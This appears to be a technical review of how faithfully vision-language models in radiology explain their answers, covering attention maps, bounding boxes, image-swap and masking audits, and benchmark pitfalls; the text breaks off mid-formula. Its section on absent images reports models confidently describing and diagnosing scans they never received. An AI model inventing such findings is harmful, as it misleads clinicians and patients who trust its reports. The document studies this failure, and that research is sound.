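# Explanations from vision-language models in radiology: attention maps, visual grounding and tests of faithfulness

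## The models, the explanations they give, and what makes an explanation faithful

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together and either scores how well they match or generates text. In radiology, developers mostly build these models to answer questions about a scan and to draft the report a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Most of the report-drafting models are for chest radiographs. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, attribute this to the fact that researchers can obtain large collections of chest radiographs with matching reports, such as MIMIC-CXR.

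The output often comes with an explanation, which may be a coloured heatmap over the film, a box around the finding, a paragraph of reasoning, or a list of concepts that a tool has found inside the network. Anyone who relies on it needs to know whether it shows what the model used. Most of the evidence comes from chest radiographs and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It may not carry over to CT, MRI or closed commercial products.

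### Two families of model

One family only matches images with text. Its pattern is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and training pulls the vectors of true pairs together. Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, adapted the pattern to chest films in a model called BioViL. Its image encoder produces a grid of vectors, for example 16 × 16, each standing for one area of the film. Averaging the grid gives a single vector for the whole film, and the text encoder gives a single vector for the summary of the report. Training takes a batch of $N$ films with their reports and minimizes

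$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of film $i$, $t_i$ the vector of its report, and $\tau$ a constant that the developers set to 0.5. Each fraction grows as a film and its own report become more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch. To ask such a model about an enlarged heart, an expert writes one sentence that describes the finding and one that describes its absence, and the sentence more similar to the film wins.

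Comparing the sentence in the same way with each vector in the grid, instead of with their average, gives one score per area, and these scores form a heatmap. The overall score comes from the average, so the heatmap is close to a breakdown of that score, although each vector also carries information from the pixels around its area.

The other family of models generates text. An image encoder again turns the film into vectors, and an adapter (a small module, in some models a single matrix multiplication) converts these to the format of word vectors. A language model then processes them with the question and generates an answer or a report. Hartsock and colleagues call this design single-stream and the design with separate encoders dual-stream.

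Models from different families can share an image encoder. MedGemma, a medical model that Google released openly, joins an image encoder to the Gemma 3 language model. Google tuned the encoder on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, and all but 635,000 of the images were patches of pathology slides (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). Google also released the encoder separately as MedSigLIP, which classifies images by matching them with text, as BioViL does.

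### From pixels to an answer

Suppose MedGemma is given a frontal chest film and the question "Is there cardiomegaly?", meaning an enlarged heart. Its software pads and resizes the film to 896 × 896 pixels. The encoder then divides the film into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports 4,096 vectors per image at this stage, one per patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so each vector describes its own patch in the context of the rest of the film.

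Gemma 3 then pools each block of 4 × 4 patch vectors into one, which leaves 16 × 16, or 256, vectors, and a linear projection maps them into the language model's input space (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). These vectors are the image tokens, which the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls "soft tokens". Each one represents a square 56 pixels wide, a sixteenth of the image's width. On a film 40 cm across, that is 2.5 cm, and a heatmap made from the tokens cannot show finer detail than that.

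The words of the question follow as text tokens, and the whole sequence passes through the 34 layers of the language model. In each layer, a position takes information from other positions in proportion to its attention weights. Gu and colleagues point out that in Gemma 3 the image tokens can take information from one another but not from a question that comes after them. The image tokens are therefore the same whether the question concerns cardiomegaly or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and any selection of image information based on the question has to happen at the text positions. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary as the next word, and it answers Yes if "Yes" scores highest.

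Other models differ at almost every step. In *PaliGemma* (2024), an earlier Google design, the image tokens can attend to the question. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a patch size of 16 pixels and a maximum number of image tokens that ranges from 70 to 1,120. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), Gemma 4 12B has no image encoder and feeds pixel patches straight to the language model. One model's heatmap can therefore be much coarser than another's, and a finding about one design may not hold for another.

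A token's place in the grid only loosely indicates what it contains. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and a related model to discard 80% of the image tokens after the fifth layer. The models kept 90 to 96% of their accuracy on questions about charts and about text in photographs. Gu and colleagues favour the explanation that the surviving tokens had already absorbed what the discarded ones held. But much of a chart is blank, so some of the discarded tokens may have held nothing useful. The images were also not radiographs. Still, a highlighted square over the left lung on an attention map may reflect information from elsewhere on the film.

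This process does not require the answer to depend on the film. The word "cardiomegaly" is in the same sequence as the 256 image tokens, and a language model can answer Yes from that word alone.

### Four kinds of explanation

A heatmap colours each region of the film by a score. The scores may come from attention weights, which makes the heatmap an attention map, or from another attribution method (any procedure that scores the parts of an input by their supposed importance to the output). Anyone who presents a heatmap as an explanation claims that the answer depended more on the hot regions than on the cold ones. *MEDIC-AD* (2026), which introduces a medical model with visual grounding, makes this claim strongly, saying that attention heatmaps reveal "the internal correspondence between textual semantics and spatial evidence". The review *Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Ma and colleagues,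 2026) also counts heatmaps among the ways to make a diagnosis transparent. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, offers to map each answer to "the image regions that drove it", but it also calls its methods exploratory and not yet validated. That caution looks justified, because *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several types of attribution method, including attention, and found that they often miss the evidence behind a prediction.

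Models usually write a box as text, generating its four coordinates the same way they generate words. *RadSight* (2026) gives an example in which the reference box for a pneumothorax is [0.58, 0.22, 0.75, 0.34], in fractions of the image's width and height. The RadSight model wrote [0.56, 0.21, 0.75, 0.34]. A competing model wrote [0.248, 0.136, 0.792, 0.725], which contains the reference box but has nearly sixteen times its area. Some models also produce grounded reports, in which each localizable finding has its own box or boxes; *MAIRA-2* (2024) is an early example. A box is a claim about where a finding lies in the patient, and it becomes a claim about the model only when someone offers it as the reason for the answer.

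Some evidence supports keeping those claims separate. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to MedGemma with the same architecture and the same frozen image encoder. On a test of drawing boxes around regions in chest films, the average overlap with the reference boxes (the shared area divided by the combined area, in percent) rose from 3.1 for the older 4B model to 38.0 for the new one. The older model classified chest films about as well as the new one, though it could hardly produce a usable box. Boxing can therefore improve without much change in classification, and a good box is weak evidence about how the same model reached a Yes answer.

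Written reasoning is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Presenting it as an explanation implies that the steps led to the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on clinical image challenges. More than a third of the model's correct answers came with a flawed rationale, most often a misreading of the image. In such cases, either the model was right by luck or something other than the stated steps produced the answer.

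Named internal features can be found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. A person or another model then tries to name each feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* does this for the encoder of Gemma 3, with a Gemma 3 model supplying the names. Listing "enlarged heart silhouette" beside a Yes would claim both that the feature stands for what its name suggests and that the answer depended on it, and either claim can be false even if the other is true.

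### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if it looks right to a human reader.

Suppose a model answers "Is there cardiomegaly?" from the word "cardiomegaly" alone, and its developers show an attention map with warm colours over the heart. A radiologist would find the map plausible, but it is unfaithful, because the model would give the same answer for any other patient's film. The map can highlight the heart anyway, because attention weights exist whether or not the answer depends on the information they carry, every uneven map has a hottest part, and the heart lies near the middle of a frontal film, where a vague central blob would also fall. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, call the heatmaps they tested on several medical models "reassuring but not faithful".

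Some models disregard the film. Lotfinia and colleagues asked a set of open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, gave a usable answer to 2,513 of the questions, and every one of those answers was Yes. Accuracy may not reveal this problem. On the 452 questions in the set for which the finding was always present, a model that always answered Yes would have scored 100%. A text-only control (a language model that answers the same questions without receiving the image) scored 91.8% on these questions, higher than the multimodal models that did use the film.

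Conversely, a faithful map can look wrong. Suppose one hospital stamps its films with a marker in the corner, treats many patients with heart failure, and supplied much of the training data. A model could learn to answer Yes whenever the marker is there. A faithful map for this model would highlight the corner and not the heart. Many readers would dismiss the map as broken, although the fault is in the model. This example is invented, but similar shortcuts have been reported. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work in which medical image classifiers exploited scanner artifacts and acquisition signals that correlate with how common a disease is. Boecking and colleagues warn that a model can learn to treat chest tubes as a sign of pneumothorax, because tubes in the images correlate with mentions of the condition in the reports.

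Agreement between a heatmap and a radiologist's marks is therefore primarily evidence of plausibility. It bears on faithfulness only if the model's answer depends on the marked region. Even then, the ideal map is not obvious. For example, radiologists judge heart size by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest. A model that did the same would also depend on the chest wall, so a faithful map would extend beyond any outline of the heart.

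### The annotated datasets

Most of the annotations used in the tests below come from five datasets. MS-CXR, which Boecking and colleagues released with BioViL, links bounding boxes to text, as does PadChest-GR, from Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (*PadChest-GR*, 2024). *Anatomical grounding pre-training for medical phrase grounding* (2025) describes Chest ImaGenome, which covers anatomy instead of disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan use the other two, CheXlocalize and VinDr-CXR.

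| Dataset | What the marks show | Form | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | The region that a radiology phrase describes; eight findings, 1,153 image–phrase pairs | Boxes | Boecking and colleagues |
| CheXlocalize | Findings of ten types | Outlines (pixel masks) | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| VinDr-CXR | Findings | Boxes | Sadanandan and Behzadan |
| Chest ImaGenome | 29 anatomical structures, such as "left lung base"; 242,072 images | Boxes | *Anatomical grounding pre-training for medical phrase grounding* |
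| PadChest-GR | Each localizable finding sentence of a report; 4,555 studies, 7,037 sentences on findings present | Boxes | Coelho de Castro and colleagues |

The shape of a marked region matters because a box around the heart also includes corners of lung that an outline would leave out. What the region marks also matters. A Chest ImaGenome box on the left lung base marks anatomy, so it is correct whether or not the lung is diseased.

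Developers also train on some of these marks. Google used Chest ImaGenome boxes in training MedGemma 1.5 and reported the jump from 3.1 to 38.0 on held-out images from the same dataset. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) turns the VinDr-CXR marks into prompts that ask a model to draw a box around a named disease. When a model is tested on a dataset it trained on, a high score may partly reflect that it has learned how that dataset's annotators draw their marks.

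### The order of the checks

The first check is for image use, the degree to which the answer changes with the content of the image when the question stays fixed. If the answer does depend on the image, the second check is whether it depends on the region that shows the finding. Comparing a heatmap with radiologists' marks, or hiding its hot regions to see whether the answer changes, is worthwhile only after these two checks. Boxes, written reasoning and internal features need separate tests. The effect of all these explanations on clinicians also needs testing, because clinicians may find an unfaithful explanation persuasive.

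Image use comes first because a heatmap means nothing if the model ignores the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan set two conditions for a faithful heatmap. The answer must depend on the image, and the map must highlight the regions where occlusion (hiding part of the image from the model) changes that answer. One of their results shows why checking only the second condition is not enough. On films from the PadChest collection, they compared attention maps with maps of how occlusion changed the answer. The two maps disagreed slightly for MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. They agreed slightly for LLaVA-RAD, a chest-film model, with a rank correlation of +0.137, which alone would have made it look like the most faithful of the group. But both signals behind that correlation were close to zero. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, and hiding the regions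 that radiologists had marked hardly affected its output.

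## Checking that the model uses the image, and the right part of it

If a model's answer depends on the image, a different image should sometimes produce a different answer. Lotfinia and colleagues' audit keeps the wording of the question fixed, changes the image, and counts how often the answer changes. They also hide parts of the image to see whether the answer depends on the region that shows the finding.

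### The questions and the systems

The audit's 2,548 yes-or-no questions concern frontal chest films from 1,608 patients. In 452 questions, taken from MS-CXR, the finding is always present and a radiologist has marked it with a box. Another 1,400 come from MIMIC-CXR. Of these, 1,300 cover 13 findings (support devices count as one), with 50 films that show each finding and 50 that don't. The other 100 ask whether a normal study shows any acute abnormality. The questions in both sets follow the same template, such as "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and ask for a one-word answer. The remaining 696 questions quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the film accurately. In 576 of them, the sentence contains a planted error, such as a wrong location or severity.

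Five of the eight open-weight systems receive both the film and the question. Two are text-only controls: DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, and MedGemma-27B-text, which is a multimodal model despite its name but which the auditors called without an image. The eighth is a vision-only reference that combines RAD-DINO, an image encoder from Microsoft, with a logistic regression classifier for each finding, and it never receives the question. These three systems show how well a system can perform from the wording or the film alone.

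The auditors also checked that the models received the images. Adding an image lengthened the prompt by a fixed number of tokens (578 for LLaVA-Med-7B). That model therefore received the images but did not use them when it answered Yes to every question.

### Swapping in another patient's film

For each question about a finding, Lotfinia and colleagues drew two replacement films from other patients. One has the same label as the original for that finding and the other has the opposite label. A model that uses the film well keeps its answer under the same-label swap and changes it under the opposite-label swap. Only answers that were correct on the original film count. If $F$ is the share of them that change under the opposite-label swap (the flip rate) and $S$ is the share that change under the same-label swap, the swap premium is

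$$P = F - S.$$

The subtraction matters because some models change their answers when the picture changes, even if the label stays the same. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't. Its premium is therefore 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.9, so there is no good evidence that its answers depend on the finding.

The premium can also be read as a measure of accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a changed answer is the right one for the opposite-label film, and an unchanged answer is the right one for the same-label film. Each question contributes one film with the finding and one without. It follows that $F + (1 - S)$ equals sensitivity (the share of films with the finding that get a Yes) plus specificity (the share without it that get a No), both measured on the replacement films:

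$$P = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

A system that gives the same answer to every film scores zero here, whatever that answer is.

The table gives results in percent and the premium in percentage points. The last column covers the 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the film.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, film needed |
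|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no film) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
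| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no film) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

The vision-only reference cannot answer the sentence questions, so its accuracies cover only the questions about findings. Gemma's premium is slightly below the difference between its two rates because the premium includes only questions that Gemma answered under both swaps.

Lotfinia and colleagues classify the systems by a rule they set before running the opposite-label swap. Four systems use the image, meaning that the 95% interval of each one's premium lies entirely above zero. LLaVA-Med-7B ignores the image, as do the two controls, by design. Mistral is unstable. Each system stayed in the same category when tested on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford collection.

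Using the image is a weak requirement, though. For roughly half of the questions they had answered correctly, these four systems gave the same answer when the film showed the opposite. That average hides large differences between findings. On pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems reversed 66.7 to 91.6% of their correct answers, but on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) three of them reversed only 2.3 to 5.7%. For a buyer who cares about atelectasis, the figure for that finding is more useful than the average.

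A positive premium also doesn't show which features of the film the model used. The replacements match the original only on the label of one finding, so the other findings, the tubes and the type of exposure can all differ. A model may, for example, treat a portable film as a sign of disease, because staff mostly take portable films of sicker patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues restricted the analysis to questions where all three films had the same view, the premiums of the four systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. Most of the effect remained, but a model could still be responding to a chest tube instead of a pneumothorax.

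### Removing the film is a weaker test

A common shortcut is to delete the image and measure how far accuracy falls. Lotfinia and colleagues tried three versions: no image, one fixed picture of random noise, and one photograph of a cat. Shown the noise or the cat, the three multimodal systems that use the film said No to every question about a finding that they answered. (Gemma mostly declined the cat, with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".)

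Accuracy with the image removed then depends on how many questions have No as their correct answer. A model that always answers No whenever the image is removed would score 53.6% on the MIMIC-CXR block and zero on the MS-CXR block. The choice of block could therefore make the same model appear to rely on the image a little or completely.

Agreement between answers with and without the film is also easy to over-read. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a single output whether a model used the image it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore labels each answer by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the image, and it treats the label as a proxy. On yes-or-no questions the proxy is noisy, because two unrelated answers often coincide. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) gives averages over 21 combinations of model and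 dataset:

| Input | Accuracy | Share of Yes answers | Agreement with the real-image answer | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 48.7% | – | 0.871 |
| Text only | 54.4% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 0.790 |
| Black image | 54.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% | 0.794 |
| Random image | 56.0% | 29.4% | 61.9% | 0.901 |

Most of the 60% agreement seems to be coincidence, although the paper takes it as a sign that models keep many of their decisions without the right image. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, these shares of Yes would still produce agreement of about 50% ($0.487 \times 0.496 + 0.513 \times 0.504 \approx 0.50$ for text only). This correction is rough because the figures are averages. The agreement is also far below the 99.1% that Sadanandan and Behzadan measured for LLaVA-RAD. The confidence column is more worrying, because on average the models were more confident with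 a random image than with the real one.

### Why pooled accuracy hides all this

MedGemma-27B-text, which was given no images, scored 55.3% on the pooled questions, ahead of two multimodal systems. It was correct on 415 of the 452 MS-CXR questions, 650 of the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions, and 205 of the 445 sentence questions that it answered. Its score on the last two blocks together was 46.3%, so the MS-CXR block, where the correct answer is always Yes, raises the total by nine points. The model answers Yes to 92.6% of all questions about findings, which explains its 91.8% on that block, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B.

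The way the audit counts refusals also raises the control's accuracy. The headline figure leaves out 251 sentence questions for which the control's output was a request for the image, which is a reasonable response. Counting these as errors lowers the control's pooled accuracy to 49.8%.

Balanced accuracy removes the reward for a lucky habit:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

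A model that always answers Yes has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however common the finding is. On the questions about findings, LLaVA-Med-7B drops from 59.7% accuracy to 50.0% balanced accuracy, and the text-only control drops from 57.5% to 49.4%. The control can't do much better than 50%, because its prompt is the same whether or not the film shows pneumonia.

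On the 1,976 questions that need the film, all four systems that use the image beat the control, but not by much. On the questions that both the system and the control answered, Gemma-4-26B leads by 10.4 points, Qwen3-VL-32B by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. The vision-only reference, a small encoder with a linear classifier, leads by 16.5 points, so the films contained usable evidence that the much larger multimodal models did not turn into correct answers.

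The two measures differ most on the questions about report sentences, where Gemma and Qwen beat the control by almost 29 points in accuracy but by less than one point in balanced accuracy. Most of the sentences are wrong, so answering "No" more often raises accuracy whether or not the model can identify the wrong ones.

On CheXpert, where the mix of labels is different, the control's tendency to answer Yes gave it an accuracy of 47.1%, below the 52.9% it would have got by always answering No.

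Comparisons with radiologists can go wrong in the same way. In the audit's reader study, two radiologists read 200 films, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. When the finding was present, the systems that use the film detected it about as often as the radiologists did, but they also answered Yes on 40 to 49% of the films without it. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who saw the films at 512 × 512 pixels while the systems received them at 224 × 224.

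The ranking reversed on a separate set of 80 films, all with the finding present. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while the text-only control scored 83.8% and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered Yes, scored 100%. The auditors deliberately included many films that were hard for the models, so these scores do not describe ordinary practice. But they do show that a test with no films without the finding cannot support a claim that a model outperforms radiologists.

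### Hiding the marked region

For the second check, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on the 452 MS-CXR questions and measured the share of correct answers that changed. This is the region-hiding rate, which they call the causal grounding rate. Because a black rectangle may disturb a model wherever it is placed, they also tested one of the same size elsewhere on the image. The localization premium is the region-hiding rate minus the share of answers that change under this irrelevant mask. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, the premium is 33.5 − 5.6 = 27.9 percentage points.

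They tried placing the irrelevant mask in the image corner farthest from the box and, separately, in an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, corner hidden | Premium (corner) | Changed, matched region hidden | Premium (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
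| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Neither position is a perfect control. A corner often contains little anatomy, so hiding it probably understates the effect of placing a black box anywhere over the lungs. The mirrored mask can overstate that effect, because it hides real evidence when a disease affects both lungs. The true value plausibly lies between the two premiums. Both are above zero for all four systems in the table, so the marked region matters more than an equal area elsewhere.

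A low rate does not show that a system is looking in the wrong place. By that measure, the vision-only reference would rank worst in the audit, because hiding the marked region changes only 6.3% of its correct answers. Yet it depends on the film more than any other system, and its answers follow the label best under the swaps.

One explanation is that the evidence for a finding can extend beyond its box. An enlarged heart, for example, often comes with congested lungs, which stay visible when the box is masked. Masking only one box when a finding has several also contributes, but it cannot be the main cause, because the reference's rate is still only 7.4% on films with a single box.

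The black box may also show how wide the heart is, because a box drawn tightly around an enlarged heart has the same width. The results for cardiomegaly fit this explanation, since hiding the heart changed 1.0% of the reference's correct answers and 3.0% of Qwen's. But it changed 48.0% of Gemma's, so if the outline is a usable cue, not every system uses it. The audit did not test this explanation directly. A mask with a shape unrelated to the finding would help to test it.

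A third possibility, suggested by the removal tests, is that a system can lose its evidence and still give the same answer because that answer is its default. Every correct answer in this block is Yes, so hiding evidence registers only if the system switches to No. The multimodal systems that use the film default to No when they have no evidence, but the vision-only reference answered Yes to 76.6% of the questions when shown pure noise. Comparing region-hiding rates between systems with different defaults is therefore risky.

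The rates also depend on how close each answer was to changing before the region was hidden. When hiding the region changed a correct answer from the reference system, the system's average confidence on the intact film had been 68.7%, compared with 91.2% when the answer stayed the same. The pattern is weaker in the other three systems. A confident answer may lose much of its support without changing, and a count of changed answers will miss that loss. Users therefore can't take high confidence as a sign that the answer rests on the marked region.

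Two radiologists took the same test and were told to judge from the rest of the film when a rectangle covered the area they needed. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%. The three multimodal systems that use the film fell between them, changing 20.5 to 27.7% on the same cases. The second radiologist was either better at inferring the hidden finding from what remained visible or more willing to try, so the lower rate does not show that this reader ignored the finding.

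Some of the boxes are also poor. Two radiologists rated 120 of them. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. They accepted every cardiomegaly box but almost none for edema (fluid in the lungs). Hiding the marked region changed 69.7% of MedGemma's correct answers on edema, but this result is hard to use because the edema boxes were mostly inaccurate and masks elsewhere also changed more answers on edema than on any other finding.

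A clearly positive localization premium is decent evidence that the marked region matters to the answer, but a low one is weak evidence that it does not. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore base their categories on the swaps, not the masks.

The wording of the question affected these rates less than might be expected, as long as it asked for a single word. When a shorter prompt left out this request, LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned nothing. The few answers the software extracted were all "No", taken from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Anyone repeating the audit should check the raw outputs before trusting the rates.

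### Answers about images that were never supplied

Large commercial models sometimes describe a scan that nobody has sent them. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this the mirage effect. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture a chest film shows, and sent them without any image to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When also told to rely on the visual evidence, most models described it this way 90 to 100% of the time. Asked to interpret a missing chest film, GPT-5 wrote a normal report in the usual format. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed absent scans 200 times in each of five medical categories, and its answers were diseases much more often than normal results.

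Other prompts give lower rates. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of close to 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions asked without the image. The models refused about 82% of the time because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis the other 18%. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Asadi and colleagues found that models notice the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interface, and that a line in the prompt announcing one attachment removes most of that protection. Their Gemini test included such a line. A hospital's software might well add one automatically, so the software itself should check that the image file is there. Otherwise, a failed upload could produce a confident report on an image the model never received.

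A model that answers questions without a film may still use the films it does receive, so answering without a film and ignoring one need separate tests. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B refused every question about a finding when it had no image, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and reproduced 64.3% of its correct answers. Yet both models pass the swap test.

Asadi and colleagues also tested models without the images. Four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their scores on average across six benchmarks, but this ratio doesn't account for guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, a model with 70% accuracy with images would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its score by guessing at random.

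Their more convincing result came from training a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest films, with the films removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10 points. So the questions and answer options reveal a great deal about the correct answers even without the films. A text-only control trained on the benchmark's own questions is a much stricter standard than an untrained one, and a multimodal model trained on the same benchmark ought to be compared with it.

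A text-only control should also use the same prompt as the test with images. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. They infer that the model has two modes of operation, which is speculative. But the result suggests that mentioning the missing image can lead to an underestimate of how well the model can answer from the text alone.

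To correct for this, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions with images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, it fell to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter itself probably explains part of that drop, because it also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck and keeps questions with misleading wording. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

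Training can reduce answers about absent images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that eliminates answers to blank images but also causes some refusals on valid ones. The remaining failures involve real scans of the right kind that belong to a different question. Another patient's chest film, for example, can still be used to answer "Is there cardiomegaly?" No model could tell from the pixels that the film is the wrong one, so only the system that matches scans to patients can catch the error.

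### Closed models

Lotfinia and colleagues did not audit closed models, because part of their analysis needs the probabilities of individual words. Most evidence on closed models comes from deleting the image, which has the weaknesses described above. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.89% on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.56% without the images. Other models that scored similarly with the images fell by quite different amounts without them. The questions include a short case history from which a doctor could often guess the answer too, so a good score without the image is not in itself a fault. The images also come from radiology, dermatology, pathology and other fields, so the results are not specific to chest films.

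*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, makes better use of the same intervention. It tests models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,579 questions with images, and sorts each question by whether the model is right only with the image, only without it, both times or neither. The change in accuracy is the share right only with the image minus the share right only without it. Keeping these shares separate matters because they can cancel. If a model is right only with the image on 20% of questions and only without it on 15%, the image raises its accuracy by just 5 points, although it changes whether the model is right on 35% of questions.

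*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the opposite-label swap and covers much newer models. It erases a lesion from a scan and tests whether the model still reports it. On 150 test cases, under up to six variations of prompt and settings, Gemini 4 Argon still reported the erased lesion 37 to 53% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 38 to 54%, and GPT-6 Astra 38 to 66%. Erasing has the advantage over swapping that the patient, the view and the equipment stay the same. However, the edit may leave traces of the disease elsewhere in the scan that give the model a reason to report the lesion, a problem that swapping avoids. Even so, rates this high make it unsafe to assume that the strongest closed models no longer have this problem. The swaps could test this on chest films, since they need only labelled films and the model's answers,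 and the full audit takes a few thousand extra queries per system.

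## How an attention map is made and why it says little about what drove the answer

If a model passes the swap test, its answers depend on something in the film, and a radiologist will want to know what. Developers often respond with an attention map, which displays attention weights the model already computes. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) describes visualizing these weights as the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model. But the weights only show where one position in the model collected information, not how that information affected the answer.

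### The attention formula

Each layer of the language model contains several attention heads, which copy information between positions. In one head, the weight with which position $i$ draws on position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad q_i=x_iW_Q,\quad k_j=x_jW_K$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which each head learned in training, turn these vectors into queries ($q$) and keys ($k$). A position gets a high weight when its key matches the query. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. The sum runs over every position $m$ that position $i$ can draw on, so the weights add up to one. A text position can usually draw on itself and everything before it, including the image tokens.

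The head then adds the following to the vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$$

Another learned matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from each position. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas for vision-language models. An attention map shows $\alpha_{ij}$ but leaves out $x_jW_{OV}$, the information the head passes on.

### From weights to a heatmap

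For MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan start from the last text token, take its weights on the 256 image tokens, and average them over all heads in layers 10 to 20:

$$a_p=\frac{1}{11H}\sum_{\ell=10}^{20}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,p}$$

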